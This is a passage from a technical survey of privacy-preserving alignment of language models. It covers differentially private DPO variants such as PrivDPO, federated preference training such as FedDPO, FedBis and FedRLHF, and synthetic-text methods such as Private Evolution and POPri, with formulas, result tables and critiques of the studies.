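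The correction also amplifies the effect of tampering with labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) proved in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that an attacker who alters some labels after the random flipping is harder to defend against than one who alters them before it. This is roughly because the corrected loss gives each recorded label extra weight to make up for the flips, and a label altered afterwards gets that weight even though the altered label wasn't subject to random flipping.

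Teku and colleagues instead use a partly trained model to help relabel the data. They randomly flip each label with a fixed probability, train a first model on half of the pairs, and use it to label the other half. Each pair in that second half then has two uncertain labels, the randomized one and the model's. The privacy budget fixes the error rate of the randomized labels, and they estimate the model's error rate from how often the two labels disagree. They then choose the more probable label. With only two sources, this means always choosing the label from the source with the lower error rate. The first model therefore helps only if it is right more often than the randomized labels, which requires an accuracy above 52% at ε = 0.1 and above 73% at ε = 1.

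GPT-4 rated the final model's answers as good as or better than those from plain flipping in between 46% and 86% of comparisons, depending on the model, dataset and privacy budget. The method also usually beat DP-SGD, though the comparison used DP-SGD batches of only four records. Jiang and colleagues object that the fine-tuning before the first stage uses some of the preference data without protection, so the whole process does not satisfy their definition.

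### Randomising one number per pair

Jiang and colleagues' own method, PrivDPO, starts from the gradient of the DPO loss. Let v be the direction in which the model's parameters have to move to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one:

v = ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)

The gradient for the pair is −βψv, where

ψ = σ( β log [ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] )

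The preference intensity, ψ, is the probability that the rejected answer would win if the model's own implied rewards were correct. It starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the model learns the pair, so pairs that the model already gets right have little effect.

Had the person chosen the other answer, the gradient would have been −β(ψ − 1)v. The two possible gradients lie on the same line through parameter space, however many billions of parameters the model has. An attacker who knows the text can work out this line, so there is no point in hiding it. The choice affects only a single number, which is either ψ or ψ − 1. PrivDPO replaces that number with a random one:

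- ψ + 1 / (e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1 / (e^ε − 1), with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1)

With ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the result is 1.082 with probability 0.731 and −1.082 with probability 0.269, which averages to ψ. If the person had preferred the other answer, the two probabilities would be swapped. Each value is therefore at most e times as likely under one preference as under the other, which is what ε = 1 requires.

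The two values are not always symmetric. Once the model has partly learned the pair and ψ has fallen to 0.2, they are 0.782 and −1.382, and the average again equals ψ. The noise for a single pair is large, with a standard deviation of 0.96 at ε = 1. Averaging over a batch of 64 pairs reduces it to about 0.12 if their gradients point in similar directions.

PrivDPO is label flipping with the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. For an unflipped pair, that loss increases ψ by q / (1 − 2q), which equals PrivDPO's value of 1 / (e^ε − 1) when q = 1 / (1 + e^ε). For a flipped pair, it gives PrivDPO's other value. Jiang and colleagues do not cite this loss or include it among their baselines. They compare PrivDPO with label flipping followed by ordinary DPO, so their experiments show how much correcting the bias helps, but they don't show an advantage over the best earlier use of flipped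 labels.

Because of this equivalence, an annotator's own device could flip the label before sending it, and the company could apply the corrected loss without ever learning the true preference. PrivDPO as published assumes the company holds the true labels.

### Training with random weights

Replacing ψ with a random value ψ̃ multiplies a pair's gradient by ψ̃ / ψ. PrivDPO gets the same effect by using this ratio as a weight on the pair's loss, so it doesn't have to calculate v for individual pairs. In the example above, the weight is 2.16 or −2.16. A negative weight pushes the model away from the preference in the data.

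The program already computes ψ as part of the DPO loss, so the weights require almost no extra computation. Unlike DP-SGD, PrivDPO doesn't need a separate gradient for each pair, so it works with standard software for training large models. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each of those gradients would take up more than 100 GB. Jiang and colleagues report that PrivDPO takes almost the same time as ordinary DPO.

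The guarantee depends on using each pair only once. A second pass over the data, or a second training run with different settings, would draw new random numbers for the same preferences and raise the total budget to 2ε. With enough draws, an attacker could average out the noise. Randomly flipping labels once, storing the results and training on them with the corrected loss would avoid this. By the post-processing rule, a company could then train any number of models for any number of passes at a total budget of ε. However, the wrong labels would stay wrong, and a model that sees them repeatedly may memorise them.

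The fine-tuning stage before DPO can also reveal preferences, because developers normally train on the preferred answers alone. Jiang and colleagues instead train on both answers equally, with the loss

−½ [ log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Swapping the two answers leaves this loss unchanged, so the stage reveals nothing about the preference and uses no privacy budget. The model still learns the dataset's format and subject matter, but it also learns to imitate answers that people rejected. That could make its own answers worse where the preferred answers are much better than the rejected ones, since fine-tuning on good answers accounted for most of the gains in Gao and Yang's experiments on Anthropic-HH.

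### Results for PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, TL;DR and UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 comparisons of answers to varied instructions. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the model favours the human-preferred answer more strongly than its reference model does. The reward margin, in brackets, is the average difference between the implied rewards of the two answers. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at ε = 1.

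| Dataset | Ordinary DPO, no privacy | PrivDPO | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 64.8% (0.393) | 63.6% (0.316) | 60.3% (0.109) |
| TL;DR | 67.5% (0.497) | 67.1% (0.396) | 66.2% (0.154) |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% (0.684) | 70.8% (0.538) | 70.4% (0.218) |

PrivDPO came within about a percentage point of ordinary DPO's accuracy on all three datasets. DP-SGD had reached only 55% accuracy on Anthropic-HH at ε = 16, but it was run with poorly suited settings and protected the whole record.

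The margins overstate how clear PrivDPO's advantage over label flipping is. At ε = 1, flipping shrinks small reward differences to 46% of their true size, so its margin should be much smaller. A developer could offset part of this by lowering β, which lets the model move further for the same reward, but Jiang and colleagues used the same β throughout. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because shrinking a difference doesn't change which answer is ahead. PrivDPO's lead in accuracy is 3.3 points on Anthropic-HH but less than one point on the other two datasets. Most results come from a single run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs in preliminary tests.

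PrivDPO's advantage is larger in the written answers. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 chose PrivDPO's answers over those from label flipping in 56% to 79% of comparisons, across all three models and datasets. PrivDPO won 40% to 50% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, so privacy reduced quality, but only slightly for some models.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced PrivDPO's random step with two general-purpose methods for hiding a number. Both are also unbiased, but they allow for any secret value between −1 and 1 rather than only two, so they need more noise. At ε = 1, Duchi's mechanism, one of the two, always returns 2.16 or −2.16, twice as far from zero as PrivDPO's values at the start of training. Training with it gave 59.5% accuracy on Anthropic-HH, lower than with plain flipping, so removing the bias is not enough if it takes too much noise.

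As a rough check on leakage, they built an attack that predicts each preference from how much training changed the probabilities of the two answers. With ordinary DPO, training improved these predictions by 7 to 10 percentage points more on the training pairs than on unseen pairs. The difference was less than one point for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, and label flipping did about as well. Because the attack is simple, it gives only a lower limit on what ordinary DPO reveals.

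### Larger models

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger Qwen2.5 models on Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5.

| Parameters | PrivDPO | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| 7 billion | 63.2% | 58.9% |
| 14 billion | 65.6% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion | 65.2% | 55.5% |

These runs show that preference privacy is feasible at a size where Jiang and colleagues' DP-SGD set-up ran out of memory. They don't show how much it reduces accuracy, because for models above 3 billion parameters the paper compares it with ordinary DPO only on training time. The 32-billion-parameter model might have been much more accurate with ordinary DPO.

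The ten-point lead over label flipping at 32 billion parameters is also hard to explain. Bias alone should weaken the learned preferences without reversing them, and it should not grow with model size. Training with the corrected loss on stored, flipped labels would help show whether the bias or something else in training caused the gap.

### Survey answers as training data

Preferences don't have to be choices between two answers. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, gender roles and other sensitive subjects. They took 94 questions, had a language model rewrite each one 20 times, and trained models to predict the median answer on the survey's scale. The questions are public, so only the answers need protection. They compared three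 methods:

- Randomised response keeps the median answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1), where K is the number of possible answers, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With four options and ε = 1, it keeps the true answer 48% of the time.
- The exponential mechanism skips the median and draws an answer at random, strongly favouring common ones. The probability of answer k is proportional to exp(ε · n_k / 2), where n_k is the number of respondents who gave it.
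- DP-SGD leaves the answers unchanged and adds noise during training.

The table gives the lowest error each method achieved with Qwen3.5-9B at any budget. An error of 0.1 means the predictions were off by a tenth of the scale on average.

| Method | Lowest error | ε |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | none |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 512.8 |

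Qi and colleagues conclude that protecting labels works better than adding noise to gradients. The ranking is plausible, but results at such large budgets reveal little about privacy. At ε = 16, randomised response would change one of the 1,500 training labels in about one run out of 2,000, so its result is effectively that of another run without privacy, and its slightly lower error is probably due to chance. DP-SGD was also unlikely to do well with 1,500 records and batches of 32.

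The three budgets also protect different information. Randomised response hides the median answer of a whole group, while the exponential mechanism hides one respondent's answer within the group. The exponential mechanism has higher error partly because it nearly always selects the most common answer when the budget is large, whereas the test measures distance from the median.

Rewriting the questions may weaken the guarantee for randomised response. All 20 versions of a question have the same true label, and the paper describes adding noise to each training record separately. If the program did this, an attacker could combine the 20 noisy labels, and the privacy budget for the underlying answer would be up to 20ε. Drawing the noise once per question would fix this but leave far fewer independent labels to learn from.

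Qi and colleagues tested more useful privacy budgets in a second experiment. They trained a model on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion-poll questions with the distribution of answers in each country, and measured how closely the model's answers matched those distributions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. With randomised response, it scored 0.748 at ε = 1, which kept about 40% of the improvement, and 0.836 at ε = 5, which kept almost all of it.

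### The rest of the record

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the preference is not enough when the prompt or the answers are sensitive. PrivDPO fine-tunes directly on the prompt and both answers, without adding noise to hide the text. If a prompt contained a patient's medical report, the model could memorise the report and repeat it word for word without violating the guarantee. Gao and Yang reject partial protection for this reason. The guarantee also covers only one preference at a time, so the privacy budgets add up for annotators who label many pairs. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomised response loses much of its usefulness when it must protect all of a person's labels together.

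A company could protect users as well as annotators by combining preference privacy with other methods. It could generate synthetic prompts with differential privacy, as Yu and colleagues do, and have a model that was not trained on private text write the answers. It could then use PrivDPO to protect the annotators' choices. The users' prompts and the annotators' preferences would each have their own guarantee, and the company would not need to run DP-SGD on the preference pairs.

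## Federated alignment: training where the data is held

Most of the methods so far require the company to hold its users' prompts or judgements, at least during training. Differential privacy limits what later users can learn about that data from the model, but it doesn't stop an employee from reading the stored data or a hacker from copying it. Federated alignment trains the model where the data is held, so the company doesn't need to collect it.

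Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, argue that paid annotators may want different answers from real users, but that most users won't share their prompts and choices, and privacy law may forbid a company to train on them without consent. Organisations also have secrets, and Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, give the example of pharmaceutical companies, whose instructions may contain the composition of new drugs. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, add that one organisation often has too little data to train a good model alone. The case for training where the data is held is stronger for hospitals, law firms and businesses that cannot hand over their records than for ordinary consumers, whose chats the large providers already train on by default.

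### One round of federated fine-tuning

Sending a whole language model back and forth would be slow, so in most designs clients train and exchange only the parameters that LoRA adds, called the adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

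One round in the framework of Ye and colleagues has four steps:

1. The server sends the current adapter to the clients in the cohort.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own data, for ten steps in their experiments.
3. Each client returns its new adapter, which amounts to returning the change.
4. The server averages the adapters, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of records.

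Suppose three clients with 100, 300 and 600 records change one of the adapter's numbers by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. The server changes it by 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.05.

For a Llama 2 model with 6.7 billion parameters, each client sent 4.2 million numbers per round, or about 17 MB at four bytes each. A hundred rounds took each client one to two hours on a single graphics card. A hospital can manage this, but phones have much tighter limits on model size.

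Averaging the adapter matrices B and A separately introduces an error, because the product of the averages differs from the average of the products. If B and A were single numbers, both 1 at one client and both 3 at another, the products would be 1 and 9, which average to 5, but averaging B and A separately would give 2 × 2 = 4. The error is small as long as the clients' adapters stay close together, which is one reason to average often.

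### Federated instruction tuning and federated DPO

In step 2, clients use the SFT loss for federated instruction tuning and the DPO loss for federated DPO (FedDPO). The rest of the round is the same.

Zhang and colleagues were the first to tune a language model on instructions with federated learning. They divided a public set of 15,000 instructions among ten clients so that some clients had no examples of certain tasks, then trained a LLaMA model. GPT-4 gave the resulting model's answers a score of 130.7, about 92% of the 142.2 it gave a model trained on the pooled data.

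Ye and colleagues ran larger experiments but compared federated training only with training by one client alone. With 20 clients holding 20,000 general instructions, Llama 2 scored 3.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 2.84 for a single client. With 50 clients and 10,000 examples of financial sentiment, federated training raised average accuracy on three tests from 72% to 83%. GPT-4, which was not trained on this task, scored 73%.

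The FedDPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and five clients, two of which took part in each round. On UltraFeedback, the model's MT-Bench score was 4.05 before training, 4.35 after one client trained alone, and 4.52 after FedDPO. On Anthropic-HH, the model refused 16% of harmful requests before training, 31% after one client trained alone, and 39% after FedDPO. These results give clients a reason to take part, but they don't show how much quality a developer loses by leaving the data with the clients.

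Two small experiments compare FedDPO with DPO on pooled data. They disagree, and neither is a good guide to models of useful size. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, trained a 16-million-parameter model on 120 preference pairs spread over five clients. Pooled training ranked about 67% of held-out pairs correctly and did better than every distributed version. In Jiang and Sarkar (2026), *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, pooled training did worst, with an accuracy of about 75% against roughly 80% for a federated method. But that experiment measured accuracy on the training pairs. Also, each pooled step used four pairs while a federated round combined batches from five clients, and Jiang and Sarkar attribute the result to this difference.

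### Training a selector instead of the language model

FedDPO requires every client to train the language model itself. Wu, Liu and colleagues have clients train a selector instead, a smaller language model that reads a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". They preferred this to an ordinary reward model, which has to process the two answers separately and keep both computations in memory. Their basic method, FedBis, works as follows:

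1. A model on the user's device writes two answers to each of the user's queries, and the user picks the better one.
2. The device turns each choice into two training examples, one for each order of the answers, so that the selector cannot learn to favour whichever comes first.
3. Clients train the selector on these examples in federated rounds, 500 in the experiments, and the server averages the results.
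4. On the server, the large model writes several answers to prompts that the company already has, and the selector chooses between each pair.
5. The server trains the large model with DPO on these choices.

The last two steps resemble DPPrefSyn, which also uses preferences learned from private comparisons to label new answers. FedBis leaves the comparisons with the users but adds no noise to what it learns from them.

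FedBiscuit extends FedBis by training several selectors. A language model trained against one selector may learn to exploit that selector's mistakes instead of improving, and exploiting several at once is harder. Separate selectors can also represent groups of users with different tastes. After a short warm-up, the server sends all the selectors to every client, and each client reports how well each selector predicts a few choices the client has set aside. The server assigns each client to the selector that best predicts its choices, moving some clients to their next-best selector to keep the groups equal in size. It repeats the grouping every 50 or 100 rounds. The selectors label new answers by majority vote, so their number has to be odd.

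The first test divided the TL;DR comparisons of Reddit summaries among 53 clients, grouped by the annotator who made them. One client had a single comparison and another had almost 13,000. The table shows how often a judging model chose the trained model's summary over a human one when the selector had 0.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.3% | 76.8% |
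| FedDPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| FedBiscuit, five selectors | 74.0% | 82.0% |

Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that FedDPO did badly because the clients' pairs contained answers unlike the model's own, whereas FedBis trains the model on answers it generated. If so, part of FedBis's lead comes from the choice of answers and has little to do with federated learning.

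They attribute FedBiscuit's weaker results to the data, since the annotators had met regularly to agree on what makes a good summary. That can't be the full explanation, because FedBiscuit beat FedBis on the same data when the selector had 2 billion parameters, by 83.8% to 77.3% for Gemma. In a second test, 200 clients held comparisons of answers to Reddit questions from different topics. LLaMA's best win rate against GPT-4 was 5.6% with FedBiscuit and 5.3% with FedBis, up from 4.8% before training. The margins of error were about 0.3 points, so this test doesn't show which method is better either.

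Neither test included a selector trained on the pooled comparisons. It would have shown directly what keeping them on the clients costs.

### Running RLHF on each client

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, move the whole of RLHF to the clients. Client k trains its copy of the model on the reward

R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k

where R_k⁰ is a reward that needs no human judgement, such as fluency, and H_k is the user's feedback. The parameter λ sets how much the feedback counts, and so how personal the training is. After several local steps, each client sends the change in its model to the server, which averages the changes.

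They prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy. If J is the average reward over K clients, J* its highest possible value and J₀ its value at the start, the expected shortfall after T rounds is at most

(L / μT)(J* − J₀) + (G² + σ²) / (2μK) + (L / μ)λH_max

Here G is the greatest length of a gradient, σ² is the noise from sampling, H_max is the strongest possible feedback, and L and μ describe the shape of the objective. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with more clients. The third never shrinks, so if the feedback has any weight, the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy. The proof also assumes that a policy with a small gradient is already close to the best one, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

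A second theorem shows that as λ increases, the difference between a client's policy and the shared one grows with λ², while the shared model's performance falls and the number of samples it needs rises, both in proportion to λ.

In one experiment, ten clients learned to predict whether MovieLens users would rate a film highly. Accuracy rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds, though the model ranked films much better for some users than for others. Another experiment compared federated with centralised training, using GPT-2 and 50,000 film reviews divided among five clients with different values of λ. The federated model started slightly behind the centralised one but overtook it after about 1,500 samples. This comparison was a single run on an easy task, writing positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human feedback. It shows that local RLHF can work, but it did not test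 whether local RLHF matches centralised RLHF on real preferences.

### Clients who want different things

Averaging works well when clients want roughly the same answers. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, four clients held general, mathematical, coding and financial instructions respectively. The federated model performed best overall, but the mathematics, coding and finance clients each got a better model for their own field by training alone. For example, the mathematics client's own model solved 15% of a set of school problems, while the federated model solved 11%.

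Clients' preferences can conflict directly. If half the clients prefer one answer and half prefer the other, their DPO gradients start out equal and opposite and average to zero. With a 70–30 split, the shared model settles on a 70% preference for the majority's answer, which is wrong for the other 30% of clients. Training on pooled data would produce the same compromise. Federated training adds a further problem, because each client takes several steps towards its own optimum before the server averages their updates.

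Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, measures disagreement by κ², the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the average gradient. If all N clients take part in every round, the average squared gradient over R rounds is at most

2(F₀ − F*) / (ηER) + 2Lηζ² / N + 8L²η²Eκ²

where F₀ − F* is the gap between the initial and the lowest possible loss, η is the step size, E is the number of local steps, ζ² is the sampling noise and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. Halving the step size cuts the disagreement term to a quarter but doubles the first term, so training takes longer. Jiang also states a lower bound, according to which no algorithm can remove the effect of disagreement in every case. This is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, where the effect vanishes as the steps become smaller.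 In any case, the theory is about how well training finds the compromise, and a perfect compromise may still suit nobody.

One response is to let each client keep part of the model to itself. Jiang and Sarkar reverse the usual use of LoRA by having clients send changes to the base model to the server and keep their adapters, which learn what is particular to each client. With five clients and an 82-million-parameter model, accuracy rose for every client, from 30–60% to 75–85%. The method loses LoRA's saving in communication, because every client sends an update as large as the base model.

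Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, published in May, describe each client's preferences by a hidden vector z of 32 numbers. An encoder estimates z from the differences between the answers a client chose and those it rejected. The estimate is a probability distribution q_i, and the selector adjusts its choices according to z. Each client minimises

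−E[ log P(choices | z) ] + β · KL(q_i ‖ p_i) + λ · separation

The first term rewards a vector that predicts the client's choices. The second keeps q_i close to a prior p_i, which is an assumption about which vectors are likely. The third separates different kinds of preference. With the usual bell-curve prior and little data, the second term dominates and every client gets nearly the same uninformative vector. Koo and colleagues therefore build each client's prior from the distributions of other clients, and the client learns which of them to rely on. After training, the server uses DPO to produce a single language model that takes z as an extra input.

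Anthropic-HH was split among the clients so that half had only helpfulness comparisons and half had only harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o then compared Gemma-2B's answers with those of a fixed baseline.

| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
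| Variational method | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

The method also worked for new clients without further training, with win rates of 63% and 91%, and it kept its lead when one group made up only a fifth of the clients. But the test suited it unusually well, because there were exactly two kinds of client and the researchers set the algorithm to look for two. Real users differ in many overlapping ways, and a person who wants helpful answers usually wants harmless ones too. The experiments also lack a comparison with the same method on pooled data.

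### The case for decentralised alignment

In November 2026, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar argued that distributed training should become a standard way to align language models. They use "distributed training" to mean both federated learning and a version without a server, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. They give three reasons.

The first is privacy and control over data. A doctor's rating of a diagnosis may be linked to a patient's record, and sending it to a developer may break data protection law. They concede that this depends on consent, de-identification and the jurisdiction, but still call training that shares only privatised updates "architecturally compliant". That claim is too strong, because whether a design is lawful also depends on what the updates reveal.

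The second is representation. Central annotation relies on people a company can recruit and pay, which favours English speakers in rich countries. A rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could contribute its judgements without giving up its data. But the usual averaging method weights each client by its number of records, so a small clinic would barely affect the shared model.

Their third reason is robustness and scale. New clients bring their own data and computing power, and an attacker who controls one client can corrupt only that client's contribution. The server can limit the damage by discarding updates that differ sharply from the rest. But a community with sincere, unusual preferences also sends unusual updates, which the server may discard too, so this defence conflicts with the second reason. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar acknowledge that no existing method can distinguish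 such a community from an attacker.

They also answer several objections. One is that central alignment already works, and they reply that regulation and wider use are changing the conditions in which it does. Another is that nobody is accountable for a model without a central server. Here they soften their position somewhat and propose that a small group of known institutions audit the process.

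Their main technical concern is reference drift. DPO measures progress against a reference model, so clients with different reference models optimize different objectives. They propose that the server periodically replace every client's reference with the current shared model. In their experiment, this lowered FedDPO's final loss from about 0.69 to 0.62, while pooled training reached 0.42. These losses are hard to compare because each reset makes the model equal to its reference, which returns the loss to 0.69. Ye and colleagues rule out drift more simply, by giving every client the same reference model and never changing it.

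### Which designs have a formal guarantee

None of the main designs has a differential privacy guarantee as published. They rely on the data staying with the client.

| Design | What each client sends | Protection beyond keeping data local |
|---|---|---|
| Federated instruction tuning and FedDPO | Its adapter | None |
| FedBis | Its version of the selector | None |
| FedBiscuit | The same, plus its loss on every selector | None |
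| FedRLHF | The change in its model | None |
| Personalised FedDPO | The change in the base model | None |
| Variational method | Its selector components, plus the mean and variance of its preference vector | None |

Ye et al. and Fan et al. mention that differential privacy could be added. Wu, Liu et al. suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined update. This would stop the server from inspecting any single client's selector, but it would not limit what the combined selector reveals.

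Only Jiang, Liu and Sarkar added noise in these experiments, in a small test with stated privacy budgets (ε) from 0.5 to 5. They set the noise with a formula for a single release, although each run had 50 rounds, and they report no total ε. The stated ε therefore does not cover the finished model.

An attacker can sometimes recover text from a client's update, and the methods for handling disagreement reveal more. In FedBiscuit, the server learns which group a client's preferences fit best. In the variational method, the server receives a summary of each client's preferences and passes it to other clients. In the experiment on Anthropic-HH, that summary was designed to show which of the two camps a client belonged to. Secure aggregation can't hide the summary, because the method needs each client's separately.

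FedBis would be the easiest of these designs to make private. If the clients trained the selector with differential privacy, the post-processing rule would extend the guarantee to the server's labels and the large model trained on them. FedDPO would need noise in the language model's updates, and the variational method would also have to protect the preference vectors.

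## Two alternatives to training on the device

Phones can't hold a language model with several billion parameters, let alone train one. They are also unreliable participants in federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on users' devices over 38 days. A device could take part only while it was plugged in, on wifi and sufficiently charged. Of the 35.5 million such devices that connected to the server, only 8.5 million contributed. The server never sent work to 20.5 million, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it.

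Two designs move the training to the company's servers. In one, the servers write synthetic text and the devices only report how closely it resembles their users' writing. In the other, devices upload encrypted data to hardware that lets only a published program read it. In both, the privacy unit is everything one device contributes.

### Voting on synthetic text

The first design grew out of Private Evolution, which Zinan Lin and colleagues developed for images. It relies on a public generative model and never trains that model on private data. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, describe its steps:

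1. The model writes a first set of texts without any private data.
2. It writes variations on each of them.
3. Every private text votes for the variation closest to it, as measured by an embedding model.
4. The algorithm adds random noise to the vote counts.
5. Variations with high counts survive, and the process repeats from step 2.

Yu and colleagues' redraw also uses votes from real instructions on synthetic ones, but only to select from finished text, while this method also uses the votes to influence what the model writes next. Only step 3 uses private data, and it is light enough to run on a phone.

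Apple uses this approach to improve features such as email summaries. Its servers write synthetic emails, for instance an invitation to play tennis, and send their embeddings to devices whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and sends back a signal about which synthetic email is closest. Differential privacy lets Apple learn which synthetic emails are selected most often without learning which one any particular device selected. Apple can then write variations on the popular ones, perhaps replacing tennis with football, and run another round.

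### PrE-Text

*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) tested whether synthetic text of this kind could replace on-device training. The servers vary the texts by blanking out random words and having a small language model fill the gaps. After 11 rounds, they collect the texts kept from each round and prompt LLaMA-2-7B with three at a time to write similar ones, until there are 2 million. By the post-processing rule, this expansion uses no privacy budget.

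PrE-Text trained DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, on the synthetic text and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word in users' texts. On job-related web pages divided among 1,250 simulated devices, accuracy was 71.8% at ε = 1.29. The better of two private on-device methods reached 70.3%, and a version of PrE-Text with no privacy protection reached 73.0%. PrE-Text also beat both on-device methods on the other three datasets.

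Some of this lead comes from the text LLaMA generated. Expanding public text with LLaMA, without any private data, raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.2%, an advantage the on-device methods did not have. The private votes added the remaining 1.6 points.

Because the synthetic text is on the server, a company can also use it to train models too large for a phone. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 synthetic texts raised its accuracy on the job pages from 45.8% to 52.2% at ε = 1.29, close to the 52.6% it reached without privacy. The gains on microblog posts and coding questions were only 1.1 and 1.5 points. Hou and colleagues did not run the control with expanded public text for this larger model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from users' data.

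### From similarity scores to preference pairs

Private Evolution throws away the texts that devices reject, although a comparison between a good text and a poor one is exactly what DPO learns from. POPri, which Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, introduced, uses those comparisons to train the generator. One round works as follows:

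1. The server builds 1,800 prompts. Each comes from showing the generator, LLaMA-3-8B, three public texts and asking for a fourth.
2. The generator writes ten samples for each prompt, or 18,000 in total. The server sends their embeddings to the devices in the cohort.
3. Each device calculates how similar each sample is, on average, to its own texts. This gives a list of 18,000 scores.
4. The device scales the list down to a length of at most 1, adds a small amount of noise and returns it. Secure aggregation shows the server only the total.
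5. For each prompt, the server marks the sample with the highest total as preferred and the one ranked fifth as rejected.
6. DPO trains the generator on these 1,800 pairs, and the next round starts with the updated generator.

After the last round, the generator writes a large synthetic dataset. The server trains a small model on it and sends that model to the devices.

The fifth-ranked sample is a compromise. The worst of ten is often so unlike users' texts that the generator learns little from the comparison, while the second-best is so close to the best that noise may have swapped them. The method also needs similarity scores in place of Private Evolution's votes, because many prompts would otherwise have ten samples with no votes, and the choice between them would be random.

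A single device adds too little noise to protect its own data. In a cohort of 1,000 devices, each adds noise with about 1/32 of the required standard deviation, and only the combined noise is large enough. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on secure aggregation working properly and on the devices adding their shares of the noise.

### Why scores need less noise

After clipping, a device's list of scores or its model update can change the total by a distance of at most 1. Each number in the total therefore needs the same amount of noise in both cases, for the same guarantee over the same number of rounds. But an update to DistilGPT2 has 82 million numbers, while a list of scores has 18,000. The overall length of the noise grows with the square root of that count. With a noise multiplier of 1, it is about 9,100 for the update and 134 for the scores. The contributions of 1,000 devices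 can add up to a length of at most 1,000 in either case, which is much less than the noise for the update but much more than the noise for the scores.

The scores can be short because they don't need to encode language. The public generator can already write, and the scores from the devices only indicate which of its texts it should produce more of.

Sending fewer numbers also saves bandwidth and computation on the device. The table shows the bandwidth and computing time for one round with 1,000 devices, using the same small model. The computing times for devices are for a graphics processor and would be longer on a phone.

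| Method | Numbers downloaded per device | Numbers uploaded per device | Computing time per device | Computing time on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training | 82 million | 82 million | 4.8 seconds | negligible |
| Private Evolution | 700,000 | 1,800 | 0.003 seconds | 5 minutes |
| POPri | 7 million | 18,000 | 0.01 seconds | 3.8 hours |

### Results on biology abstracts and political speeches

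Hou and colleagues tested POPri on abstracts of biology papers on bioRxiv and on speeches from the American, British and Canadian legislatures. They used only texts published after LLaMA-3-8B's training data ends, so the generator could not have memorised them. The table shows how often DistilGPT2 predicted the next word correctly, with ε = 1 for the private methods.

| Training | bioRxiv | Speeches |
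|---|---|---|
| None on this data | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Private federated training, better of two methods | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| Private Evolution, with SFT of the generator on the best samples | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Real texts in one place, no privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

The POPri paper reports that on bioRxiv, POPri closed 68% of the accuracy gap between no training and training without privacy, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-data methods and 10% for federated training. The rounded accuracies in the paper's table give 69%, 49% and 10%. On the speeches, POPri closed about 48% of the gap.

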